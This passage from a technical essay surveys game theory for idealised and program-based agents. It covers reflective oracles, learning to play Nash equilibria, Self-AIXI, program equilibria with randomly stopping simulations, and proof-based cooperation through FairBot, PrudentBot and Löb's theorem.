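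In the first of their two replies to Foster and Young, Wyeth and colleagues argue that the set of strategies is countable and that an arbitrary random number isn't available as a payoff. This reply restricts the games, since almost all real numbers are uncomputable.

The second reply is that the oracle can create the ties that rational mixing requires. Suppose 2% of a player's belief is in programs that never halt, and the rest contributes 0.49 to the overall probability that the opponent plays heads. The oracle decides how to fill in that 2%, so it can set the total anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51. If the player is indifferent at 0.503, the oracle can make the total exactly 0.503. This explains how the players can keep mixing, but the tie comes from the oracle's choice about programs that never halt, not from anything the player has learned.

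### Convergence when the players know the game

Wyeth and colleagues then apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to any computable, infinitely repeated game. If the players have beliefs about this set and play the best responses described above, then with probability 1 they will, from some time on, play almost as in an approximate Nash equilibrium. Each player needs to know its own payoffs but not the others', and doesn't need to assume that the others are rational.

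In repeated matching pennies, players who care very little about the future end up playing heads about half the time. This is surprising because Bayesian players always have a deterministic best response. But according to Leike and colleagues, a program with the oracle typically can't compute such a response. It would have to break ties between actions by a fixed rule, and it can't detect ties.

The theorem doesn't imply that equilibrium play is rational from the start. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player whose opponent has chosen rock in most earlier games. A Bayesian would naturally play paper, but the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. They see no convincing reason for players with private strategies to begin at an equilibrium. The theorem also gives no time by which the players will reach one.

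### Learning when the game is unknown

If the players don't know the rules, a grain of truth is no longer enough. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing what the game is, or even that another player exists. Each sees only its own moves and rewards.

The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds out of three. The first could win every round by always playing heads, and the second could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each agent began with a strong belief that departing from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so neither tries it and learns that the belief is false. Their predictions about what actually happens are accurate, and each acts optimally given its beliefs, but they never approach an equilibrium.

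Thompson sampling avoids this problem by making agents explore. An agent draws one of its hypotheses at random, favoring the more probable ones, instead of averaging over all of them. For a number of rounds it acts as if that hypothesis were true, then it draws again. In the example, each agent would sometimes draw a hypothesis on which a different move was safe, try that move, and see that no disaster followed.

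If all agents use Thompson sampling with suitable weights, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1. This holds in every computable game, including games that never repeat, and some limit-computable strategies achieve this result. The agents may still have false beliefs about situations that never arise, so their strategies may not be optimal in those situations.

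Exploration can also do permanent harm. If a move really did bring zero reward forever, an agent that tried it would never recover. The agent would still count as acting optimally from then on, because no later move could improve its position.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent may also be unsure what it will do later. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, called Self-AIXI. It has beliefs about its environment and separate beliefs about its own strategy. For each action, it estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as it expects to. It takes the action with the highest estimate, without searching through all its possible plans. As it observes itself choosing well, it comes to expect good choices from itself later, which improves its estimates.

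This works only if the agent's real strategy is among those it considers possible, so the grain of truth problem arises again with a single agent. Catt and colleagues assumed that this condition holds but didn't construct a set of strategies that meets it. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle meet it. The argument that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as a full planner also requires a technical condition about moves the agent doesn't usually make, and nobody has shown that any set of strategies and environments meets that condition.

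*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the two sets of beliefs. Each hypothesis its agents consider covers a whole universe, describing both how the agent acts and how everything else responds. An agent's own action can then be evidence about the other agents, for instance because they might be running the same program.

The agents in Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem use causal decision theory, so they defect in the prisoner's dilemma even against an exact copy. If we divide the points by 3 to get utilities and label defection as action 1, E outputs 1 with probability (⅓ + 1)/2, or ⅔, under every reflective oracle.

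The newer agents use evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. Suppose such an agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma but cares only about the current round. Cooperating earns one point more than defecting if the other player is a copy of the agent, and one point less if it is independent. The agent therefore cooperates when it is more than 50% sure it faces a copy.

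Suppose two identical agents of this type each start with a 10% belief that the other is a copy and a 90% belief that it has a strategy drawn independently from the same set. Both defect at first. Each time their moves match, both agents become more confident that the other is a copy, because an independent strategy might have moved differently. Let m be the probability that an independent strategy would have defected in every round so far. The odds that the other agent is a copy are 0.1 to 0.9m, so the belief passes 50% when m falls below 1/9. Both agents cooperate from that round on. If strategies that would always defect have too much weight, m never falls below 1/9 and the agents never cooperate.

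The paper proves that, in repeated games, agents of this kind converge to what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions are evidence for, and its predictions are close to what happens. The theorem requires each agent's beliefs to contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent's own strategy, and to give every possible series of moves a positive probability. Otherwise, the agent might have to condition on an action to which it gave zero probability, and the conditional probability would be undefined.

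Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria of this type, depending on the initial beliefs. The paper argues for giving copies a high initial weight, because a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But experience might never correct a poor weight, because two copies that always defect never see what would have happened if one of them had cooperated.

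A causal decision theorist would reply that cooperating is only evidence that the copy will cooperate and doesn't cause it to. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their approach with a causal test that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss. An action passes if it is still the best one after the agent takes into account the evidence that choosing it provides. Against an accurate predictor in matching pennies, heads fails because choosing it is evidence that the predictor will play tails, and tails fails for the same reason. Flipping a coin passes. In the prisoner's dilemma with a copy, only defecting passes.

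The disagreement is about decision theory, so a reflective oracle, which provides probabilities to agents of either kind, can't settle it. Fallenstein and colleagues chose the causal rule in the Nash theorem, and using the oracle doesn't require it.

### Must everyone share one oracle?

All these results about several agents assume that the agents share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. In the meeting game, suppose one friend has an oracle under which both go to the park, and the other has an oracle under which both go to the station. The first friend goes to the park and the second to the station, so they never meet, even though each oracle is right about programs that use it.

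Sharing an oracle matters less in a game with only one equilibrium, such as matching pennies. Every reflective oracle then gives the same answers to the players' queries, so two players with different oracles would still play the equilibrium. Different oracles can still cause a problem when players have to learn. A strategy that uses one oracle may not be computable with another, so a player may give no weight to its opponent's actual strategy. Ordinary computable opponents don't cause this problem, because the player considers their strategies whichever oracle it uses.

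Wyeth and colleagues suggest cases where a shared oracle might be reasonable. An agent that predicts itself can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment, even if the environment doesn't use an oracle. More speculatively, members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle. This seems plausible as a description of conventions. For example, people who grew up in the same town may all expect to meet at the station. But a shared oracle doesn't explain how they came to share that expectation.

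The theory also leaves open which equilibrium the friends will share, and it could be the one in which they often miss each other. Classical game theory has the same gap, so this isn't a reason to prefer it. Learning partly fills the gap, because the players' initial beliefs and early moves help determine which equilibrium they reach. But those beliefs also need an explanation, and they depend partly on how the oracle fills in probabilities for programs that never halt.

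A final objection is that no real agent has unlimited computing power or an oracle. Leike and colleagues describe their solution as purely theoretical but hope that limit-computability will lead to practical methods. Some caution is warranted because an agent that approximates the oracle generally can't tell whether its current answers are close to the final ones.

Fallenstein and colleagues defend the idealisation differently. Real agents have limited computing power and are also part of the world they reason about. A model without the first limitation can show which difficulties come from the second. In matching pennies, two deterministic programs could not predict each other's moves even with unlimited computing power. With a reflective oracle, each can know the other's exact probabilities and respond optimally, so being part of the world doesn't by itself rule out ideal reasoning about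 it.

In a small game, an ordinary program can do without the oracle by computing a Nash equilibrium and playing its own strategy from it. But when the game has several equilibria, two such programs do well only if they compute the same one.

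## Simulations that stop at random

A program that computes a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma and plays it will defect, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Players can do better if their programs respond to each other's code. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other programs' code and then chooses a move. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can increase their expected payoff by changing only their own program.

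Preston McAfee described a game of this kind in 1984, and others reinvented it several times. The name comes from Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which starts from the idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. The traditional payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses to study language models in program games, are a little more spread out than the earlier ones:

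| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players submit the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, each earns 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player earns at most 1, so the original pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz proved that comparing code can support many other outcomes. A set of average payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

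- Some combination of mixed strategies, with each player randomising independently, produces those payoffs.
- Each player gets at least its minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1. In one possible equilibrium, the first player cooperates 60% of the time and the second always cooperates, so they average 3.8 and 1.8 points. The second player accepts this because the first player's program defects if the second submits any other program. Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about such theorems because they also allow many outcomes that are bad for some players.

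*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* points out that Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, so every program halts. But the equilibria are brittle, because the players have to agree on the exact text of their programs beforehand. One player might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate; otherwise, defect", and the other "if the programs are different, defect; otherwise, cooperate". These programs follow the same rule, but their texts differ, so both defect.

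### A small chance of stopping

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposed a program that simulates its opponent instead of comparing source code. It avoids endless simulation by cooperating without looking at the opponent with a small probability ε, such as 0.05.

```
program G
line 1   with probability ε, output "cooperate" and stop
line 2   x = run(opponent), with G as its opponent
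line 3   output x
```

Suppose both players submit G. The first run either stops at line 1 or simulates the other player's program, which then makes its own random choice at line 1. The chain of simulations reaches length n only if the first n runs all continue past line 1, which has probability (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. This probability approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.05, fewer than 1% of chains reach 100 simulations.

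The last run in the chain cooperates. The run that started it copies that move, and so on back to the first run. Both players' programs therefore cooperate, however long their chains are.

To find the average length of a chain, let m be the expected number of simulations that follow from one run of G. With probability 1 − ε, the run starts one simulation, which leads to m more on average. So m = (1 − ε)(1 + m), which gives m = (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 0.05, the average is 19.

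Most of this work is wasted, since each simulation only passes the same move back. Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler could draw the length of the chain at random and work out the result directly. When G plays another copy of itself, the compiler could even skip the draw, because G always cooperates.

Only one of the two programs has to stop at random. If G plays against a program that always simulates its opponent and copies the move, every second run in the chain has a chance of stopping. The chain is about twice as long on average, but it still ends with probability 1, and both programs cooperate.

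Unlike a program with a depth limit, G gives the simulated opponent the same input as the real one, so an opponent can't choose to cooperate only in simulations. The simulated opponent may still make a different random choice from the real one.

Oesterheld compares G with tit-for-tat. Stopping at line 1 is like playing the first round, and each simulation is like looking back one round. Other strategies for repeated games can become programs in the same way, as long as they look only at the opponent's last move.

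### How large the chance can be

A program that always defects earns 5 points when G stops at line 1 and 1 point otherwise. On average it earns 5ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 4ε, which is less than the 3 points from cooperating when ε is below ½.

But a program that defects only some of the time can do better. Suppose it defects with probability q. G defects with probability (1 − ε)q, and its move is independent of the opponent's move in the real game. Multiplying out the four combinations of moves gives the opponent an average of

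3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q<sup>2</sup>.

If ε is at most ⅓, neither term containing q is ever positive, so no opponent can average more than 3. If ε is above ⅓, an opponent can gain by defecting occasionally. Two copies of G are therefore an equilibrium only if ε is at most ⅓.

| ε | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent defects half the time | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 2.34 | 1.20 |
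| ⅓ | 3 | 2.83 | 2.33 |
| ½ | 3 | 3.13 | 3.00 |

An opponent can gain by defecting occasionally because G responds to a simulated move rather than the real one. The two moves can differ, so G may cooperate with an opponent that defects, or defect against one that cooperates.

The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. It is ½ with the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and ⅔ with the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 used in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). The note also shows that G and several programs that search for proofs cooperate with each other, but that G and the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself do not.

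G also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 5 points instead of 3. Filan finds this disappointing. Oesterheld replies that a player who knows the theory may have a reason to submit such a program. For example, the player could choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that first checks how the opponent treats the program that always cooperates. The second program would punish any opponent that exploits the first. This is a good reason for caution against a sophisticated opponent, but a weak one in a tournament, where Oesterheld expects many entries that don't work.

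It is also hard to write a program G that exploits only opponents that would still cooperate if G defected, because running an opponent against G shows only how the opponent responds to G as written.

### Why three players are harder

With three players, the natural extension of G simulates both opponents unless it stops at line 1. Each run starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average, which is 1.9 if ε is 0.05. The second level therefore has 3.61 simulations on average, and the tenth has about 613. Some simulations stop at every level, but the rest start enough new ones that the average number keeps growing.

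Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such a program may never halt. Let f(t) be the probability that all simulations end within t levels. Then f(0) = ε, and for larger t,

f(t) = ε + (1 − ε)f(t − 1)<sup>2</sup>,

because the run must either stop at once or start two simulations that both end within t − 1 levels. If f(t − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), this equation implies that f(t) is too. Since f(0) is below that bound, so is every later value. With ε at 0.05, a run halts with a probability of at most 1/19, or about 5%.

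Raising ε to ½ would make the program halt with probability 1, but its expected running time would still be infinite, and it would ignore its opponents half the time.

A program can also simulate only one opponent, chosen at random. This works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma where each cooperator gives every player 1 point and each defector keeps 2 points. If one player defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), partly by copying the defector and partly by copying each other. On average, the defector gains q points from its own defection and loses 2q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) points from the others' defections, so it makes no net gain if ε is at most ⅓.

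Simulation that stops at random fails when the players have to punish one particular defector. Suppose players 2 and 3 can each either give every player 3 points or keep 8 points. Player 1 can only move 3 points from one of them to the other, or do nothing. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell which of them to punish, because player 2 may have defected first or may have been punishing player 3.

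### Shared random numbers

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program finds the first number below ε and counts the numbers before it. If there are none, it plays its opening move. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, on shorter versions of the list.

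For example, suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02.

| Numbers removed from the front | First number left | Numbers before the first one below ε |
|---|---|---|
| None (the real run) | 0.62 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0 |

The real program simulates every program with 3, 2 and 1 numbers removed from the list. These simulations act as rounds 1, 2 and 3 of a repeated game, and the real move is round 4. A program in round 3 simulates only rounds 1 and 2, so the simulations can't nest deeper than the count in the first row. Some number on the list is below ε with probability 1, so the programs halt with probability 1.

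A program can't determine how many numbers have already been removed from its list, so it can't distinguish the real round from a simulated one. It also has access to the whole history of simulated moves, so Player 1 in the last example can now determine who defected first.

The programs have to store their results to finish in a reasonable time. With three players and a count of 19, a program that repeated every simulation from scratch would run about 275 billion of them. Only 57 of these are different, because three programs run in each of the 19 earlier rounds. Without storage, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs halt with probability 1. Storing results makes the expected running time finite and at most polynomial in 1/ε, provided the players' strategies are quick to compute.

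With shared random numbers, programs of this kind can achieve every set of payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax payoff. This includes payoffs that the players can reach only by coordinating their random choices, which Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover.

The result requires the programs to discourage the use of private random numbers, since a choice based on them may differ between a simulation and the real game. Rice's theorem implies that no program can always determine whether another program's output depends on its private random numbers. The programs therefore check only whether a simulated program reads its private random numbers, and can punish it if it does.

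The players also have to agree on the source of the random numbers and on ε. If their values of ε differ slightly, the programs still halt, but they no longer all play the same repeated game. This requirement is milder than agreeing on an exact text, though Oesterheld acknowledges that it is a drawback the original program doesn't have.

### Without shared random numbers

If each player has only a private list, a program can still pass shortened copies of its own list to the programs it simulates. Every program still halts, but each now simulates a different history, so two players may reach different conclusions about whether a third has defected.

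This does no harm if each player's move adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. Player 1's problem of whom to punish is an example. If player 2 defects with probability q, it gains 5q points on average. Players 1 and 3 each notice with probability at least q(1 − ε), and each can then reduce player 2's payoff by 3 points, whether or not the other notices at the same time. Player 2 therefore loses more than it gains if ε is below ⅙. For all games of this type, Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can reach any payoffs that independent strategies can produce, as long as those payoffs are above the minimax level.

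In other games, taking several samples can help. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, and sending it doubles it to $6. Player 2 then either returns $4 or keeps everything. Player 2 submits a program that always returns $4. Player 1's program simulates player 2's program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both simulations return $4.

If player 2's program kept everything with probability q, it would pass both checks with probability (1 − q)<sup>2</sup> and earn 2 + 4q dollars on average when it did. The product is never more than $2, so player 2 can't gain by sometimes keeping everything. A single check would not be enough, because player 2 could then earn $2.25 on average by keeping everything a quarter of the time. Two checks are possible here because player 2's program runs no simulations of its own, so running it twice can't start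 a growing tree of simulations.

#### An equilibrium that simulation cannot reach

Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation alone cannot reach every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's theorem. Their example has three pirates with 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect by running off with the gold, or hire a lawyer. The table shows what pirate 1 gets.

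| What the other two do | Pirate 1 cooperates | Pirate 1 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 | 14 |
| One cooperates, one hires a lawyer | 10 | 14 |
| Both hire a lawyer | 9 | 9 |
| Both defect | 0 | 14 |

Pirate 2 faces the same payoffs. Hiring lawyers can limit a defector's payoff to 9, but only if both of the other pirates do it at the same time. Since each pirate gets 10 when all three cooperate, which is more than 9, Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium in which they always cooperate.

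The proof covers programs that use the others' code only by running it. It excludes running an opponent against a copy-checking program, because this would reintroduce text comparison. It also excludes programs designed to run forever when they detect a defection.

The random numbers a program receives determine its depth, the number of levels of simulation it goes through. A program can detect what another does at a given depth only if its own depth is greater. A pirate can therefore submit a program that defects only at high depths, where other programs are less likely to detect it.

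Suppose all three pirates always cooperate in equilibrium. Let t be the largest number such that pirate 1's depth is at least t with probability ¾ or more. Pirate 1 could switch to a program that defects whenever its depth is at least t.

1. The others can't deter this by defecting too. Pirate 1 would still get 14 gold pieces at least ¾ of the time, for an average of at least 10.5.
2. So they must hire lawyers. Let x be the probability that pirate 1 defects and y the probability that pirate 2 notices. Even if pirate 3 always notices, pirate 1 gains 4 pieces with probability x(1 − y) and loses 1 with probability y.
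3. To make this unprofitable, y must be at least 4x/(4x + 1). Since x is at least ¾, y must be at least ¾ as well. Pirate 2's depth must therefore be at least t + 1 with probability ¾ or more.
4. Pirate 2 could now defect whenever its depth is at least t + 1. By the same argument, pirate 1's depth must be at least t + 2 with probability ¾ or more. But t was the largest number for which this was true, which is a contradiction.

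Mixing the two punishments doesn't help. With shared random numbers, pirates 2 and 3 see the same history and hire their lawyers together, so the pirates can cooperate. It is still an open question which equilibria simulation can reach without shared random numbers.

### The default move and the need to halt

Two programs that copy each other have two consistent outcomes: both cooperate or both defect. G's default move determines which one occurs. If line 1 output "defect" instead, two copies of G would always defect. If one player's default is to cooperate and the other's is to defect, each program cooperates about half the time, depending on whose default ends the chain. Random stopping ensures the programs reach an outcome, but the players still have to choose a good default.

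In matching pennies, no pair of definite moves is consistent. Suppose each player has a 0.05 probability of playing heads without simulating anything. Otherwise, A copies the move from its simulation of B, and B plays the opposite of the move from its simulation of A. A then plays heads about 52.6% of the time and B about 50.1%, close to the Nash equilibrium. With a fixed depth limit, the winner depended on the limit, but a random depth averages over the limits, so each player wins about half the time.

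Neither program predicts the other's actual move. A gets one random sample of how B plays, independent of B's move in the real game. If B plays heads with probability b, A therefore matches it with probability close to b<sup>2</sup> + (1 − b)<sup>2</sup>, which is never below ½. A has at least a 49.9% chance of winning against any opponent that halts and can't read A's random numbers.

G needs opponents that halt when it simulates them. Against a program that runs forever, G outputs a move only if G itself stops at line 1, which happens 5% of the time. It can't screen out such programs in advance, since that would require solving the halting problem. Theorists usually exclude these programs or treat them as if they had defected.

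In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) allow only programs that halt against every other program in the game. They concentrate on programs that search for proofs, because programs that naively simulate each other may never finish. They also study players with only partial information about each other's programs, and find in prisoner's dilemma experiments that more information leads to more cooperation.

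## Predicting by proof instead of simulation

A program can sometimes determine another program's output without running it, by finding a proof about its code. Tracing the run step by step also produces such a proof, but there may be a much shorter one, as there is for the program that counts to a trillion and then outputs heads.

The simplest way to search for a proof is to list every string up to some length and check whether each one is a valid proof of the sentence in question. Each check finishes, so the search does too, even if the opponent's program would run forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point out that the result can depend on the length limit. If the opponent always defects, a limit of 10 characters is too short for any proof of this fact, but a billion characters is more than enough.

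### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot:

```
program FairBot
line 1   if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with FairBot", cooperate
line 2   otherwise, defect
```

PA is Peano arithmetic. FairBot refers to itself by quining. This version has no limit on the length of proofs, so line 1 needs an oracle that decides whether PA proves a given sentence.

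If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so it defects against a program that always defects. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This result is harder to see, because each cooperates only if PA proves that the other will. Mutual defection also looks consistent, since PA might not prove that either cooperates. Critch and colleagues put a version of this problem to about 100 graduate students and faculty members in computer science, and after five minutes of discussion, about 95% expected both programs to defect.

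### Löb's theorem

For any sentence φ, let □φ be the sentence "PA proves φ". PA can express this because proofs can have code numbers, just as programs do. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved the following theorem, in which the arrow means "implies":

> If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

In words, if PA proves that φ is true provided PA proves it, then PA proves φ outright.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA also proves the conjecture itself, even though anyone who trusts PA already believes the "if" statement.

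Levine notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let φ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1 and would therefore be inconsistent.

For two FairBots, the condition of Löb's theorem holds because of how they respond to proofs. Let C1 be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and C2 the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". PA can prove each of the first four steps below.

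1. By the programs' code, □C2 → C1 and □C1 → C2.
2. So if PA proves both C1 and C2, then both are true.
3. A proof of "C1 and C2" gives a proof of each part.
4. Therefore □(C1 and C2) → (C1 and C2).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "C1 and C2".

Both FairBots therefore find the proofs they need and cooperate. Their texts don't have to match. LaVictoire and colleagues remark that a FairBot written in BASIC would cooperate with one defined in purely mathematical terms.

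The second FairBot could not do better by defecting at the last moment. A program that did this would have different code, and PA would not prove that it cooperates, so the first FairBot would defect.

### Why there is no regress

It seems that the first FairBot needs a proof that the second finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on forever. The proof of Löb's theorem replaces this endless series with one sentence that refers to itself. A technique much like quining produces a sentence S that is equivalent to:

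> If PA proves this sentence, then both FairBots cooperate.

PA can carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose PA proves S. PA can check that proof, so it also proves "PA proves S". Combined with S, this gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there is such a proof, both FairBots find it and cooperate.
3. So if PA proves S, both FairBots cooperate. This is exactly S, so PA has now proved S.
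4. PA can check this proof too, so it proves "PA proves S". By S, both FairBots cooperate.

The argument is finite, and it doesn't follow either program's search. Only step 2 uses any facts about the FairBots.

The same reasoning can also lead to defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program that defects if it proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. It seems more trusting than FairBot, but two copies of it defect against each other, by the argument above with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. As with FairBot, both copies make the move that isn't their default, because PA proves that they do. When two programs instead copy each other using simulations that stop at random, both end up making their default move.

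### When one program copies and the other reverses

Now suppose that A tries to make the same move as B, while B tries to make the opposite move from A:

```
program A   if PA proves "B cooperates", cooperate; otherwise, defect
program B   if PA proves "A cooperates", defect; otherwise, cooperate
```

This is a ring with one reversal, like matching pennies, so no pair of moves lets both programs predict correctly. Their actual moves follow from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

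B cooperates only if PA does not prove "A cooperates". To prove that B cooperates, PA would therefore have to prove that there is some sentence it doesn't prove. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so PA would be proving its own consistency, which it can't do. A therefore finds no proof that B cooperates, and defects. Since A defects, the sentence "A cooperates" is false, and PA doesn't prove it. B therefore finds no proof that A cooperates, and cooperates.

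The outcome is definite because failing to prove a statement is different from proving it false. B cooperates, but A responds only to a proof that B cooperates, and no such proof exists. The drawback is that A never foresees B's move. B does the opposite of A, as intended, but without predicting A. PA can't prove that A defects, because A's defection would also imply that PA is consistent.

An observer with stronger axioms can predict both programs. Let PA+1 be PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, and PA+2 be PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent. PA+1 proves that A defects, and PA+2 proves that B cooperates. But by the same diagonal argument as before, A would gain nothing by searching for proofs in PA+2 instead. If A found a proof that B cooperates, it would cooperate, and PA could prove this by following A's search up to that point. B would then defect, so PA+2 would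 have proved something false.

If cooperating stands for heads and defecting for tails, A loses every round of matching pennies. But this depends on what the programs play when they find no proof. If A instead plays tails when PA proves that B plays tails, and heads otherwise, both proof searches still fail, so both programs play heads and A wins.

Proof search can also miss a consistent outcome. FairBot and the more trusting program both try to copy their opponent, so they could consistently both cooperate or both defect. Instead, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured this for searches with a large length limit, and Duclaux and colleagues proved it in a formal system where swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves.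 Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

### Proofs of limited length

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, therefore gives FairBot a limit of k characters. Let □<sub>k</sub>φ mean "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". In its simplest form, the bounded version of Löb's theorem is:

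> If the formal system proves that □<sub>k</sub>p(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves that p(k) is true for every k above some threshold.

If two FairBots with limit k find a proof that they cooperate, they do cooperate. The condition therefore holds, and they cooperate whenever k is large enough. A single proof covers all these values of k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters, so the resulting proof fits within the limit.

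Critch requires the formal system to meet these conditions:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols, as decimal notation does.
- It allows abbreviations.
- It can verify its own proofs without making them too much longer. If a sentence has a proof of n characters, the system may need more characters, E(n), to prove that such a proof exists. For any constant c, E(c log k) must grow more slowly than k.

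Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in systems designed for computers. For their own system, Duclaux and colleagues proved that E(n) is at most a polynomial of degree 16, even without abbreviations. This bound is enough for the theorem but gives only a weak guarantee for real programs. If we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, (log k)<sup>16</sup> stays above k until k is about 10<sup>33</sup>. The FairBots may start cooperating at a far lower limit, but the theorem doesn't provide that limit. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

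The theorem shows that programs that always halt can cooperate by proof without having identical code. Critch extends it to pairs with different search limits. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and must search further when the opponent's code is longer.

Limiting the length of proofs changes the result for the copier A and the reverser B. B still always cooperates. If B found a proof that A cooperates, B would defect. But A would really cooperate, which it does only after finding a proof that B cooperates, so A would have proved something false. B's search is now finite, however, so a long enough proof can go through every candidate and show that the search fails. If A's limit is exponentially larger than B's, A can find this proof, predict that B will cooperate, and cooperate too. As with simulation, the program with more resources can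 predict the other.

If their limits are equal, A's move depends on an unsolved problem. A cooperates only if the system can prove, in about k symbols, that no proof of about k symbols leads to a contradiction. Such a proof needs at least k<sup>ε</sup> symbols for some ε above 0, but nobody knows whether about k symbols are enough. Duclaux and colleagues find the same difficulty in several other matches.

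### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

The table shows PrudentBot's move first and the opponent's second.

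| Opponent | FairBot in place of PrudentBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, cooperate |
| Always defects | Defect, defect | Defect, defect |
| FairBot | Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate |
| PrudentBot | Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate |

PrudentBot needs the stronger theory, PA+1, for its second condition. Suppose its opponent is FairBot. FairBot defects against the program that always defects because PA doesn't prove that this program cooperates. PA proves that the program defects, so proving that PA doesn't also prove the opposite would mean proving that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects against this program. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would never cooperate with FairBot or with a copy of itself.

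PA can prove that the required proof in PA+1 exists. That leaves only the first condition, and the argument for two FairBots applies again.

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to defend exploiting unconditional cooperators. A person with a cold could be in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse. Nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends. However, no program does best against every opponent, because for any program somebody can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program.

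Duclaux and colleagues built a version of PrudentBot that uses a single length limit for both proof searches. It can't move to a stronger theory, so it has to prove within that limit that another search fails. Whether it cooperates with FairBot, or even with itself, depends on the same unsolved problem about short consistency proofs.

### The cost of searching and the choice of axioms

Searching through all strings in order would take far too long in practice. With 100 possible characters, there are 10<sup>80</sup> strings of 40 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs happened to check the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. The running time therefore depends on how well the programs search, but somebody still has to find the proof or write a program that can find it.

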